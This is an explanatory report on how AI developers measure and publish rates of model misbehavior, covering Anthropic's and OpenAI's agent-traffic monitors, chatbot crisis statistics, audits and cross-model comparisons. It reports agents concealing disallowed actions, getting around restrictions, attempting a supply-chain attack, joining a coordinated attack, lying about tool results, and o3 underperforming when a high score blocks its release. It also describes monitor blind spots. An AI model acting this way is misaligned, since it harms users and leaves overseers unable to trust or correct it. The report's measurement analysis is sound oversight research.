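Anthropic also monitors internal agent traffic after the fact. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its own models, Anthropic has two such monitors, which cover different shares of the traffic. One uses Claude Opus 4.6 and checks every extended-thinking completion from common agent scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. It receives only the completion, not the rest of the transcript, and the completion may not show, for example, that the user had permitted an unusual action.

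Checking only a sample would be enough to estimate the rate of a common behavior, but not to find individual serious incidents. With a 10% sample, Anthropic would measure the same rate on average but miss about nine out of ten one-time incidents.

Most of the rates in the Mythos Preview card are upper limits, and they mainly describe versions of the model that Anthropic's staff used before the final one.

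| Behavior | Published figure | Counted out of |
|---|---|---|
| Taking an action it appeared to recognize as disallowed, then trying to conceal it | Under 0.001% | Interactions in internal testing |
| Clear cover-ups | Under 0.0001%, or one in a million | Claude Code transcripts |
| Trying to get around restrictions | Under 0.01% | Completions |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user likely intended | Under 0.01% | Completions |
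| Clearly dishonest behavior | Under 0.0002% | Completions |
| Unauthorized transfer of data | Under 0.0002% | Completions |
| Significant incidents | "A few dozen" | Not given |

The two figures for concealment are compatible, although they differ by a factor of ten. Both are upper limits, their units differ, and the second counts only clear cases. Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version but warns that the rate may be higher in other kinds of use.

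Anthropic gives no totals with these figures, so readers can't convert the percentages to counts or the few dozen incidents to a rate. For example, 36 incidents would be about 0.004% of a million completions but about 0.00004% of 100 million.

An agent usually produces a new completion after each tool result, so a 300-action task may contain about 300 completions. If at most 0.01% of completions contain an attempt to get around a restriction, up to 3% of such tasks could contain one. If the limit is 0.0002%, up to 0.06% of them could.

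The unit also matters for comparisons within the card. Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes during training, and tried to get around restrictions of any kind in under 0.01% of completions during internal use. These rates aren't directly comparable, because an episode is a whole attempt at a task, while a completion may be one step out of hundreds. Per task, the behavior could easily have been rarer in training than in use, even though the training figure is at least five times as high.

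Anthropic reports the same upper bound for later models. In July 2026, it found that Opus 5 had tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In a September 2026 card, it gives the same bound for unwanted actions by Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures can't show whether the models are improving, because a rate that fell from 0.009% to 0.001% would be reported as under 0.01% both times.

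The Opus 5 figure covers earlier snapshots as well as the released model, and the monitored traffic includes some evaluation transcripts. Evaluations designed to provoke misbehavior would raise the rate, while routine tests of ability would probably lower it.

Replay has not reliably found the worst cases at Anthropic. Before allowing agentic use of Mythos Preview inside the company, Anthropic tested it for 24 hours, and one test replayed a week of real prompts to internal coding agents. The most concerning behaviors appeared only later, in monitored use. Anthropic says this is partly because many of these behaviors are rare, so finding them takes many transcripts, and partly because its tests did not put enough pressure on the model in long tasks. The same reasons may explain why OpenAI's replay found no level 4 cases.

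### Severity

A total rate gives every flagged action the same weight. In one incident at Anthropic, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop a single evaluation. The model stopped all similar evaluations, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful.

Suppose that in a million turns, an agent wastes five minutes of someone's time on 1,000 occasions and once destroys an eight-hour day's work for each of 200 people. The small mistakes lose about 83 hours in total, and the large one loses 1,600. Halving the number of small mistakes would almost halve the flagged rate but reduce the lost time by only about 2.5%.

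When a new model replaces an old one, reckless or destructive actions can become rarer but more consequential. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview took such actions at a uniquely low rate, but that they tended to have more dramatic consequences than the actions of less capable models.

A single event can also change a company's view of the risk. Anthropic raised its assessment of the overall risk from misalignment from "very low" in the Opus 5 card to "low" in its August risk report. According to ai.rud.is, the main reason was an agent's attempted supply chain attack, in which it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project that other software might use. Anthropic acknowledged that its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". One such attempt among millions of completions would have almost no effect on a rate reported only as under 0.01%.

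### Employees as users

Most of these rates come from people who work at AI companies, who use agents in unusual ways. Anthropic's staff often gave Mythos Preview more access than they had given earlier models and checked on it less. They also used early versions that the public never received. Those conditions probably raise the rate of serious incidents.

Other differences could make internal rates lower than customers' rates. Employees are likely to notice a mistake sooner than a novice would, and fewer of them will deliberately misuse an agent. Their projects also differ from customers' projects. It is therefore hard to predict even whether the rate for customers would be higher or lower. Outside partners reported no serious alignment-related incidents in small-scale testing of Mythos Preview, but a small trial could easily miss something that occurs once in 10,000 tasks.

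### Failures that occur together

Agents' failures can also cluster in particular situations. Anthropic found that attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the model lacked the access it needed for a task, or when it couldn't finish because of a bug or an outage, which can affect many agents at once.

Suppose 1% of completions happen during outages, and the agent tries to get around a restriction in 0.5% of those and in no others. The average rate would be 0.005%, well within Anthropic's published limit. But a task of 300 completions during an outage would have about a 78% chance of containing at least one attempt, if attempts within the outage were independent.

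Agents can also influence each other. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that in July 2026 about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents under evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This could be counted as one case or as 700, but the 700 would not be independent of each other.

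By contrast, Anthropic reports that each of its own cybersecurity incidents involved a single instance of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents. But copies of one model may still fail in the same way without communicating, since they can react similarly to the same obstacle.

When failures come in bursts, the dates of a measurement matter as much as the number of completions. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covers events only up to July 15. If most of a year's misbehavior came from one bad week, the measured rate would be far below the yearly average in most months and far above it in the month with that week.

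## What people outside the companies can check

The rates for coding agents, like those for chats, come from records only the developers hold. To recompute a rate, an outside researcher would need the logs, the classifier's instructions and the labeled conversations the developer used for validation. For deception, the researcher would also need the model's raw chain of thought, which OpenAI does not make public.

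People outside the companies can't draw a fresh sample without the logs, or tell how the classifier treated borderline cases without its instructions. Williams and colleagues give a short description of each of their 20 categories, which is much less than a grader needs. Outsiders would also need the validation set to judge how far a published precision such as 81% applies to ordinary traffic.

### The demand for evidence

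Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued for more disclosure in a New York Times essay that, according to Raicu, appeared the day after OpenAI published its crisis figures in October 2025. Two weeks earlier, Sam Altman had said that OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. In the version of the essay reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, Adler says OpenAI should prove that the problems have been mitigated. He wants regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and notes that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data regularly.

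His main objection to the October figures was that they came "without comparison to rates from the past few months", as quoted by Deepfake Watch. OpenAI could probably have made that comparison. A developer that still has its older logs can run its current classifier on them and publish rates for several months together, using the same definitions. Publishing on a fixed schedule would also make it harder to release only the flattering results.

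OpenAI does not appear to have replied to the essay directly. Williams and colleagues later published part of what Adler wanted by measuring the same categories of misbehavior in four successive models. But there is still only one published figure for the share of users in crisis.

Developers have a strong reason to keep the logs private. People write to chatbots about their illnesses, their families and their plans to kill themselves, and a long personal story can identify someone even after software has removed the names. Williams and colleagues stripped identifying information from the traffic and report only aggregate rates.

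Privacy doesn't require a developer to withhold the size of its sample, the number of flags or the classifier's error rates. The developer may have a different reason to withhold the classifier's instructions if they also control a live safeguard, because publishing them could help people get around it.

### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can partly replace the private logs with public ones. WildChat is a public dataset of anonymized ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Researchers collected it by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through ChatGPT to people who agreed to the release of their conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether replaying these conversations could predict the behavior of much newer models. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final response in 100,000 WildChat conversations, graded the results, and compared the rates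 with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

On average, estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44, and estimates from recent private conversations were off by a factor of 1.75. If the true rate were 20 per 100,000, being off by a factor of 2.44 would give an estimate of about 8 or 49, and a factor of 1.75 would give about 11 or 35.

WildChat also correctly predicted the better-behaved of two models in 63.9% of comparisons. Guessing would be right half the time, so this is useful evidence but too weak to settle a close comparison.

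OpenAI's graders normally read the model's reasoning when checking for misleading behaviors, but outsiders would have to grade without it. When the researchers withheld the reasoning, the average error in these categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. But an estimate can be close to the true rate even if the grader flags the wrong responses. Without the reasoning, for example, a grader has no direct way to tell a fabricated fact from an honest mistake.

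An outsider would probably do worse than these results suggest. The researchers used OpenAI's own graders and could check their estimates against production rates. An outsider with their own grader and no production rates couldn't tell whether an estimate was off by a factor of two or twenty.

Sampling error also matters for the rarest categories. At GPT-5.4's measured rate, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about four unsafe self-harm responses, so chance alone could explain an error as large as the WildChat average.

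WildChat differs from current traffic in ways that a larger sample wouldn't fix. People who know strangers will read their conversations are probably less likely to mention suicidal plans. The earlier responses in each conversation come from old models, and the dataset has little of the tool use that is now common.

Long conversations also get less weight in the WildChat test than in the private replay. For the replay, the researchers sampled from all user messages, so a conversation with 50 user messages was 50 times as likely to appear as a conversation with one. The WildChat test used only the final response from each selected conversation. *DelusionEval* (2026), a paper on chatbot behaviors linked to delusions, argues that general chat datasets don't capture the long conversations and emotional dynamics of vulnerable users.

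Public chats are most useful for rough comparisons of how models handle ordinary requests. Researchers can use them to run the same test on models from different companies, which is difficult with private logs. Williams and colleagues caution that WildChat may predict the behavior of OpenAI's models better than that of others, because its users were talking to ChatGPT. They also caution that nobody has validated a similar substitute for coding agents.

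Outsiders can't check the share of users in crisis by replaying WildChat with a new model, because this changes only the model's responses. The users' messages are still from 2023 and 2024.

### Conversations donated by people who were harmed

Some people have given researchers the kind of conversation that WildChat lacks. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who, by their own account or a relative's, were psychologically harmed by using a chatbot. Participants came through a survey, the Human Line Project (a support organization for people harmed by AI), and journalists who had investigated individual cases. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

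The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user expressing suicidal thoughts. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes, but codes about self-harm and violence required at least a 9 to reduce false alarms.

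To check the model's coding, the researchers labeled 560 messages by hand. For each code, they took ten messages that the model had marked and ten at random. The model agreed with the majority of the human raters 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the humans. For one code, a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities, kappa was only 0.08, so the reported frequency of that code is very weak evidence of how often it happened.

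Two researchers also read every message that the classifier had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages (85%) and 82 of 133 violent ones (62%). These percentages measure the classifier's precision on the study's logs, but not its recall, because the researchers did not search the unmarked messages in the same way.

The logs show the order of events, which a weekly rate can't. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at a similar point. Romantic messages may have prolonged the conversations, or users who were already attached may have been more likely to write romantic messages and to keep talking.

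The study also shows how harmful the worst conversations can be. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% (about seven cases). When they expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases according to the paper's chart, although one passage in the text gives 17%.

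None of this shows how common such harm is. A study could end up with the same 19 volunteers whether 1,000 people or a million have had similar experiences. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so every participant's logs were certain to contain some.

The participants were also extremely heavy users, averaging about 20,600 messages each, including the chatbot's replies. If they wrote half of those, a typical ChatGPT user, who sends 26 messages a week, would need more than seven years to send as many.

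Even the rates within the logs don't describe other users, because the researchers chose participants for their delusions. The 69 suicidal messages are about 0.02% of all messages in the logs, or 0.035% if half the messages came from users. OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT as a whole is higher, at 0.05%, but it includes implicit signs, while the researchers counted only explicit statements. The difference therefore doesn't show that people who suffered delusions were less suicidal than the average user.

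A comparison group would make donated logs more informative. If equally heavy users who came to no harm also donated theirs, researchers could see which patterns are more common in the harmful conversations. They still couldn't estimate prevalence without knowing how many users each group represents.

Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and public health authorities, through secure repositories. They have published their codes and software, which a company could run on its own traffic. But they will not release the full logs that participants donated, because the logs could reveal who the participants are.

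### California's count of crisis referrals

The first mandatory figures will come from California. The state's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it may include general products such as ChatGPT as well as those marketed as companions.

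An operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 1, 2027, it must also report each year how many referrals it issued in the preceding calendar year and how it detects and responds to suicidal thoughts. The first reports should therefore contain counts for 2026. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data online.

The count depends on the operator's detector as well as its users:

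referrals = (suicidal conversations × recall + other conversations × false positive rate) × referrals per flagged conversation

Suppose four operators each have a million conversations a year, and users express suicidal thoughts in 1,000 of them.

| Operator | Recall | False positive rate | Referrals per flagged conversation | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.01% | 1 | 600 |
| B | 90% | 0.01% | 1 | 1,000 |
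| C | 90% | 0.1% | 1 | 1,900 |
| D | 90% | 0.01% | 3 | 3,000 |

Operator A has the lowest count because it misses half the people who need help. If it adopted B's detector, its count would rise by two thirds even if nothing changed among its users. Operator D uses the same detector as B but repeats the referral during a conversation.

Under the law, the report may contain only the referral count and the operator's protocols, so it can't include the number of users or the detector's error rates, which would explain these differences. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law doesn't specify a method or a minimum accuracy. As the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out, operators will also need logs that let them count referrals accurately.

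The law could push the counts up. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a missed case could cost an operator much more than an unnecessary referral. Operators may therefore refer people on weaker evidence.

Earlier versions of the bill would have given the public more information. According to a California Legislature analysis, one version would have required operators to report how many times they detected suicidal thoughts and how many times the chatbot brought up suicide with a user. The second count would have described the model's behavior, which a referral count doesn't. That version also required regular audits by an independent third party. The final law omits both counts and the audits.

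A California State Assembly analysis describes a later bill that would require operators to pause a conversation after a credible expression of crisis until a human moderator reviews it. Operators would also have to report to the state each year. If they also had to publish how often moderators agreed with the detector, readers could estimate the detector's precision, but not how many cases it missed.

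### How auditors examined Meta and YouTube

Social media companies have published prevalence rates for years, and some have had outsiders examine them. Meta estimates the share of content views on Facebook and Instagram that are of material that breaks its rules. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), at least two people review each item in a sample of views, and a third decides if they disagree. For late 2021, Meta estimated a prevalence of 0.02% to 0.03% for hate speech on Facebook and at most 0.05% for suicide and self-injury.

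Rare events are still hard to measure when people label the sample. If three reviewers each independently marked 1% of harmless posts as hate speech, their majority vote would wrongly flag about 0.03% of those posts, which is as much as the entire published rate. The reviewers would have to be considerably more accurate than that, and a majority vote helps little when all three misread a rule in the same way.

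Sarang (2020) announced on Meta's behalf, in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*, that an outside firm would assess the company's figures. The accounting firm EY published its opinion 21 months later, in May 2022. EY found that the metrics for the last quarter of 2021 were "fairly stated, in all material respects" and that Meta's internal controls were suitably designed.

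EY examined how Meta collected, processed, combined and published its data, and who had access to the systems. As one control, Meta calculates each metric at least twice with separate software and investigates any difference above 0.1% (Meta, 2022). EY expressly gave no opinion on whether Meta had identified and labeled violating content correctly. If reviewers had missed half the hate speech in the sample, the published rate would have been half the true one, and EY could still have given the same opinion.

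YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view rate: the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. In early 2021, it was 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. Google, which owns YouTube, paid Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to review the statistics. In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021), Barnett judged the sampling method sound. He worked from documents and conversations with staff, without access to the underlying data or code, and did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the human reviews.

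YouTube uses its classifier only to divide views into groups for stratified sampling. People then decide which sampled videos break the rules. A poor classifier would widen the margin of error but wouldn't make the estimate too high or too low on average. OpenAI calculates its production rates directly from its classifier's labels, so the classifier's errors carry into the published figures.

A rate based on human labels still depends on how a violation is defined. Wakabayashi (2021) pointed out in the New York Times that YouTube's rate could fall only because the company judged fewer videos to be violations. In 2025, stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised the rate, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

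It also matters who chooses the auditor. The Media Rating Council, an industry body, engaged the auditor for another YouTube metric, the advertiser safety error rate. It applied guidelines developed with several trade associations, so Google neither chose the auditor nor wrote the standard alone.

AI developers could copy YouTube's method, but they would need more labels. YouTube samples around 4,000 views a day, or nearly 1.5 million a year. At a violation rate of 0.18%, a plain random sample of that size would contain about 2,600 violations. At GPT-5.4's rate for unsafe self-harm responses, a sample of the same size would contain about 54 such responses. Reading chats also intrudes on users far more than watching public videos, so a developer would probably have to limit the sample to people who had agreed to it.

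An audit like EY's could confirm that a developer had counted its classifier's flags correctly. To check whether the flags were right, the auditor would have to read conversations and label them without seeing the classifier's output. The auditor would need a few hundred flagged conversations to estimate precision and many more unflagged ones to estimate recall. This could be done under a confidentiality agreement, with the auditor publishing only the counts.

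## Comparing rates across models, dates and companies

An audit can show whether a single rate is right, but two correct rates may not be comparable. The main disclosures differ in almost everything that affects a rate.

| Published rate | Describes | Unit | Traffic covered | Classifier | Published error rates | Human review | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: deception, 2.1% | gpt-5-thinking, near-final version | Response | "Representative" of production; exclusions not disclosed | Chain-of-thought monitor; model not disclosed | Precision 81%, recall 84% on an internal dataset | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
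| OpenAI: suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% | Users | User, per week | ChatGPT; exclusions not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | One week; date not disclosed |
| Williams and colleagues: unsafe self-harm responses, 3.7 per 100,000 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Turn | ChatGPT, without Enterprise, attachments or Temporary Chats | GPT-5 Thinking | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | March 12–26, 2026 |
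| Anthropic: affective conversations, 2.9% | Users | Conversation | Claude.ai, Free and Pro | Claude | 84.3% agreement with people | 100 shared conversations | April 6–18, 2025 |
| Anthropic: severe reality distortion potential, 0.076% | Model and user together | Conversation | Claude.ai, consumer accounts | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.5 | Screen kept almost 90%; over 95% of ratings within one level | Validation only | December 12–19, 2025 |
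| OpenAI: level 3 misalignment, 0.01% | GPT-5.5 as a coding agent | Turn | Employees' tasks, replayed | Misalignment monitor; model not disclosed | Recall 97.6% on 21 transcripts; precision not disclosed | Groups of flagged tasks | "Recent"; dates not disclosed |
| Anthropic: getting around restrictions, under 0.01% | Claude Opus 5 as an agent | Completion | Internal use and some evaluations | Claude monitor | None known | Not known | Up to July 2026 |

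Only the deception figure has both a precision and a recall. No two rows have the same unit, classifier and kind of traffic.

### Did deception halve after GPT-5?

GPT-5.4's rates for eight misleading behaviors add up to at most 1.13% of turns. In August 2025, OpenAI's monitor flagged 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses. It looks as if deception nearly halved in seven months.

But the two totals cover different behavior. The 2025 monitor flagged any response that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, as well as some missing citations. The 2026 total covers eight separately graded categories, so it leaves out any deception that fits none of them. One of the eight, asking for needless confirmation, isn't deception under the 2025 definition.

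The classifiers and the traffic changed too. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5 Thinking separate instructions for each category and published no precision or recall for the results. They also left out Enterprise accounts and conversations with attachments, which OpenAI may have included in 2025.

OpenAI measured GPT-5.2 both ways, which gives a rough idea of how much these changes matter. Its system card reported a deception rate of 1.6%, while the eight later categories add up to at most 0.95%, about 40% lower. If the new method lowered gpt-5-thinking's rate by the same proportion, its 2.1% would become about 1.25%, and GPT-5.4's 1.13% would be only a tenth lower than that.

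That correction is rough, because it assumes that the change of method affects both models equally and that OpenAI's monitor stayed the same between the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cards. Still, it shows that most of the apparent fall could come from changes in measurement. Under the 2026 method alone, the total rose slightly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

A fair comparison of two models would give them the same requests and use the same graders on their responses. OpenAI describes such a comparison on its alignment research blog. It replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and used one grader model to check all the responses for 19 kinds of misbehavior.

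### Dividing unsafe responses by suicidal messages

OpenAI estimates that 50 of every 100,000 ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. GPT-5.4 gives 3.7 unsafe self-harm responses per 100,000 turns. Dividing 3.7 by 50 suggests that ChatGPT responds unsafely to about 7% of suicidal messages. With roughly 9 million such messages a week, that would be more than 600,000 unsafe responses a week.

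Dividing 3.7 by 50 gives a valid failure rate only if every unsafe response was a reply to one of the 50 messages. Williams and colleagues count any unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide, which could include instructions given to someone who says they are writing a novel. OpenAI might not count that person's message as a sign of suicidal thoughts. If only one of the 3.7 unsafe responses was a reply to a message that OpenAI counted, the failure rate would be 2%.

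The 7.4% would be an upper limit if the two figures were otherwise comparable, but the 50 comes from ChatGPT as a whole in 2025 and the 3.7 from one reasoning model in March 2026. People who choose a reasoning model may write about suicide more or less often than other users. If GPT-5.4 received only 25 such messages per 100,000, the limit would double to about 15%.

The classifiers' errors matter as well. If half of the 50 messages were false alarms, the number of real ones would again be 25.

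To calculate the failure rate properly, OpenAI would have to find the messages with signs of suicidal thoughts and grade the responses to those same messages. It would also need to estimate how many such messages its classifier misses, since the model may handle subtle signs worse than explicit ones.

### ChatGPT and Claude

Comparisons between companies usually involve even more differences. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 turns. Anthropic found severe reality distortion potential in 76 of every 100,000 Claude.ai conversations. The two studies used different categories, and one counted turns while the other counted conversations, so the roughly 15-fold gap does not by itself show that Claude is worse.

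Much of that gap could come from the difference in units. If each ChatGPT conversation had ten responses and no conversation had more than one bad response, a rate of 5.2 per 100,000 turns would equal 52 per 100,000 conversations. Claude's rate would then be only about 1.5 times as high.

Differences in definitions could reverse the ranking. Anthropic's severe category includes fabricated information, which Williams and colleagues count separately. They found fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns, and adding even a quarter of those would put ChatGPT's rate per turn above Claude's rate per conversation. The two companies also define fabrication differently, so these figures don't show which product is safer.

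The rates for coding agents aren't comparable, although they look even more alike, because one is per turn and the other is per completion, and a turn can contain many completions. OpenAI reports level 3 misalignment in 0.01% of turns, and Anthropic reports attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions.

### When a comparison is sound

Two rates are comparable when they have the same unit, definition, classifier version and traffic. Sharing a company and category name is not enough. In April 2026, OpenAI estimated that its grader would flag harassment in 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 turns. In July, it estimated 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an apparent improvement of 85%.

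However, OpenAI had substantially changed its simulation in the meantime. When it replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with both models in the new version, it found no significant difference in harassment. That comparison was sensitive enough to detect a fall in bad mental health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%, so it would easily have detected a fall in harassment from 56 to 8.6 per 100,000. Most of the apparent improvement must therefore come from changes in the method or the traffic.

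Two monitors can produce different rates for nearly the same behavior, even within one paper. Williams and colleagues report that in 10.3 of every 100,000 turns, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested. In a separate analysis of the same model's live traffic, another monitor found a very similar behavior at a rate of 18 per 100,000. At the paper's approximate sample sizes, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in 20.

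Severity scales change too. OpenAI's internal replays showed more level 3 misbehavior by GPT-5.6 Sol than by GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. But OpenAI cautions that the severity levels in the GPT-5.6 card are not directly comparable to those in earlier cards, so Sol's rate can't be compared directly with the 0.01% that the GPT-5.5 card gives for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

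The best way to compare two models is to replay the same conversations with both, because this removes differences between users. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of harassment in live traffic was 2.2 times as high for GPT-5.1 as for GPT-5, but only 1.4 times as high in their replay. The rest of the increase could come from a change in what people asked for, from ChatGPT's settings or from flaws in the replay.

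A developer can also compare two models with an A/B test in live traffic, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-main and GPT-4o. According to OpenAI, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users, based on random samples of responses. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell by 64%. OpenAI calls the live results preliminary and doesn't give the underlying rates, but an A/B test is still a much better comparison than figures from different months.

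The difference between free and paid users may be due to chance, since OpenAI gives no margin of error. If it is real, the size of an improvement also depends on who uses the model. "69% less sycophantic" would then describe GPT-5 with free users in mid-2025 and might not hold for other users.

Two models' rates aren't directly comparable, even with the same classifier, if it works better on one of them. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor, so some of the drop may be because the monitor missed a larger share of Astra's misbehavior. To find out how much, OpenAI would have to measure the monitor's recall separately for each model.

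A developer that compares many categories will find some differences by chance. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce a change at least that large no more than 10% of the time, and it did not correct for the number of categories. With 20 categories, about two would pass on average even if the models were identical. A significant change in one category is therefore weaker evidence than if OpenAI had tested only that category.

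### What a traffic rate shows about a model's disposition

People often read a rate as a measure of what a model is like. But a model can misreport a tool failure only when a tool fails, so the rate depends on the situations users put it in:

rate = how often the opportunity arises × chance of misbehaving when it does

The second factor is closer to what people mean by a model's disposition. Suppose a tool fails in 2,000 of every 100,000 turns, and the model hides 5% of those failures. The rate of hidden failures is 100 per 100,000 turns. If a few months later people are using the same model for longer research tasks, and tools fail in 4,000 of every 100,000 turns, the rate doubles to 200 although the model hasn't changed.

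Now suppose the developer releases a new model that hides only 3% of failures.

| Cases per 100,000 turns | Earlier traffic (2,000 failures) | Later traffic (4,000 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (hides 5%) | 100 | 200 |
| New model (hides 3%) | 60 | 120 |

The new model's rate is 40% lower than the old model's in either column. But if the new model arrives at the same time as the longer tasks, the live rate rises from 100 to 120, and a reader would conclude that the new model is 20% worse. Replaying the earlier conversations with the new model would show the improvement, a fall from 100 to 60, but 60 is only half the new live rate.

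Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on traffic from GPT-5.2 and on its own traffic. The difference in traffic alone changed GPT-5.4's rates by a factor of up to about 2.5.

A replay can also rule out a change in users as the explanation for a rising rate. The rate of lying about tools tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It rose almost as much when GPT-5.4 replayed GPT-5.2's conversations, so changes in what people asked for explain little of the increase.

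Even so, GPT-5.4 may not be more likely to lie about a given tool result. A model's own choices affect how often it uses tools, and if GPT-5.4 used them three times as often, it could produce about three times as many false reports at the same rate per result. Readers could check this if OpenAI published how many turns involve a tool and the share of those turns in which the model misreports the result.

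Two models can also have the same rate but different dispositions. One might misbehave at random in 0.01% of turns, while the other always misbehaves in one situation, which arises once in 10,000 turns, and never misbehaves otherwise. Both have a rate of 10 per 100,000. If a new product makes that situation a hundred times as common, the second model's rate will rise to 1,000 per 100,000, while the first model's will stay the same.

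### How often models recognize tests

The main argument for measuring traffic is that it shows how a model behaves in the situations people bring to it. Researchers don't have to guess which requests will cause trouble or how common they are. Real conversations also contain fewer signs of a test, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently.

Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They gave a separate copy of the model a complete conversation and asked whether the conversation was real or a test. They also used monitors to check the original model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee it.

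| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

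The first column shows only that the model can recognize tests when asked. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

The 26.8% figure for scheming tests combines 15 tests, but nearly all of it comes from one test about sabotaging safety research. That test supplied roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 samples, and the model mentioned being tested in 44% of them. In eight of the other 14 tests, it never mentioned being tested. A researcher who wants to know whether recognizing the test affected a particular result therefore needs the figure for that test.

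This comparison did not include OpenAI's hard cases, which come from real conversations. These cases may be harder to recognize as tests than ones that researchers wrote from scratch.

A model that recognizes it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI explains that the model may misjudge what the test rewards. It might carry out a dangerous instruction because it thinks the test is about obedience. A test rate can therefore be too high or too low.

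Rates of recognition in real use are subject to the same comparison problems as other rates. OpenAI manually confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT turns, while the monitor used by Williams and colleagues flagged 0.12%. OpenAI doesn't name the model behind the 0.03% and warns that rates from different models are not comparable, so these figures don't establish that only a quarter of the monitor's flags are correct.

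A model may also think about oversight without writing it down, so a low rate doesn't show that such thinking is rare. OpenAI studied this in a test that tempts a model to falsify a log. Between a late stage of o3's capabilities training and its release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to leave its reasoning about oversight unwritten.

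A model might also behave well in real traffic because it believes someone is monitoring the conversation. Its measured rate of misbehavior would then be low, but it could still misbehave where it expects no monitoring, such as on a service that promises not to keep any data.

### What stress tests can reach

A stress test puts a model in a situation that traffic has seldom or never produced. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model learns that scoring above a threshold will block its release. Ordinary users have little reason to create that situation, so we could learn almost nothing from a traffic rate about how the model handles it. The released version of o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of runs, compared with 1.7% late in capabilities training.

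Researchers can also change only one detail of a test. OpenAI made a second version in which scoring *below* the threshold would block release. During capabilities training, o3 reasoned increasingly often about being evaluated, but only in the original version, where it had a reason to underperform. This is good evidence that the incentive affected its reasoning. Such an effect is harder to see in real conversations, which differ in many ways at once.

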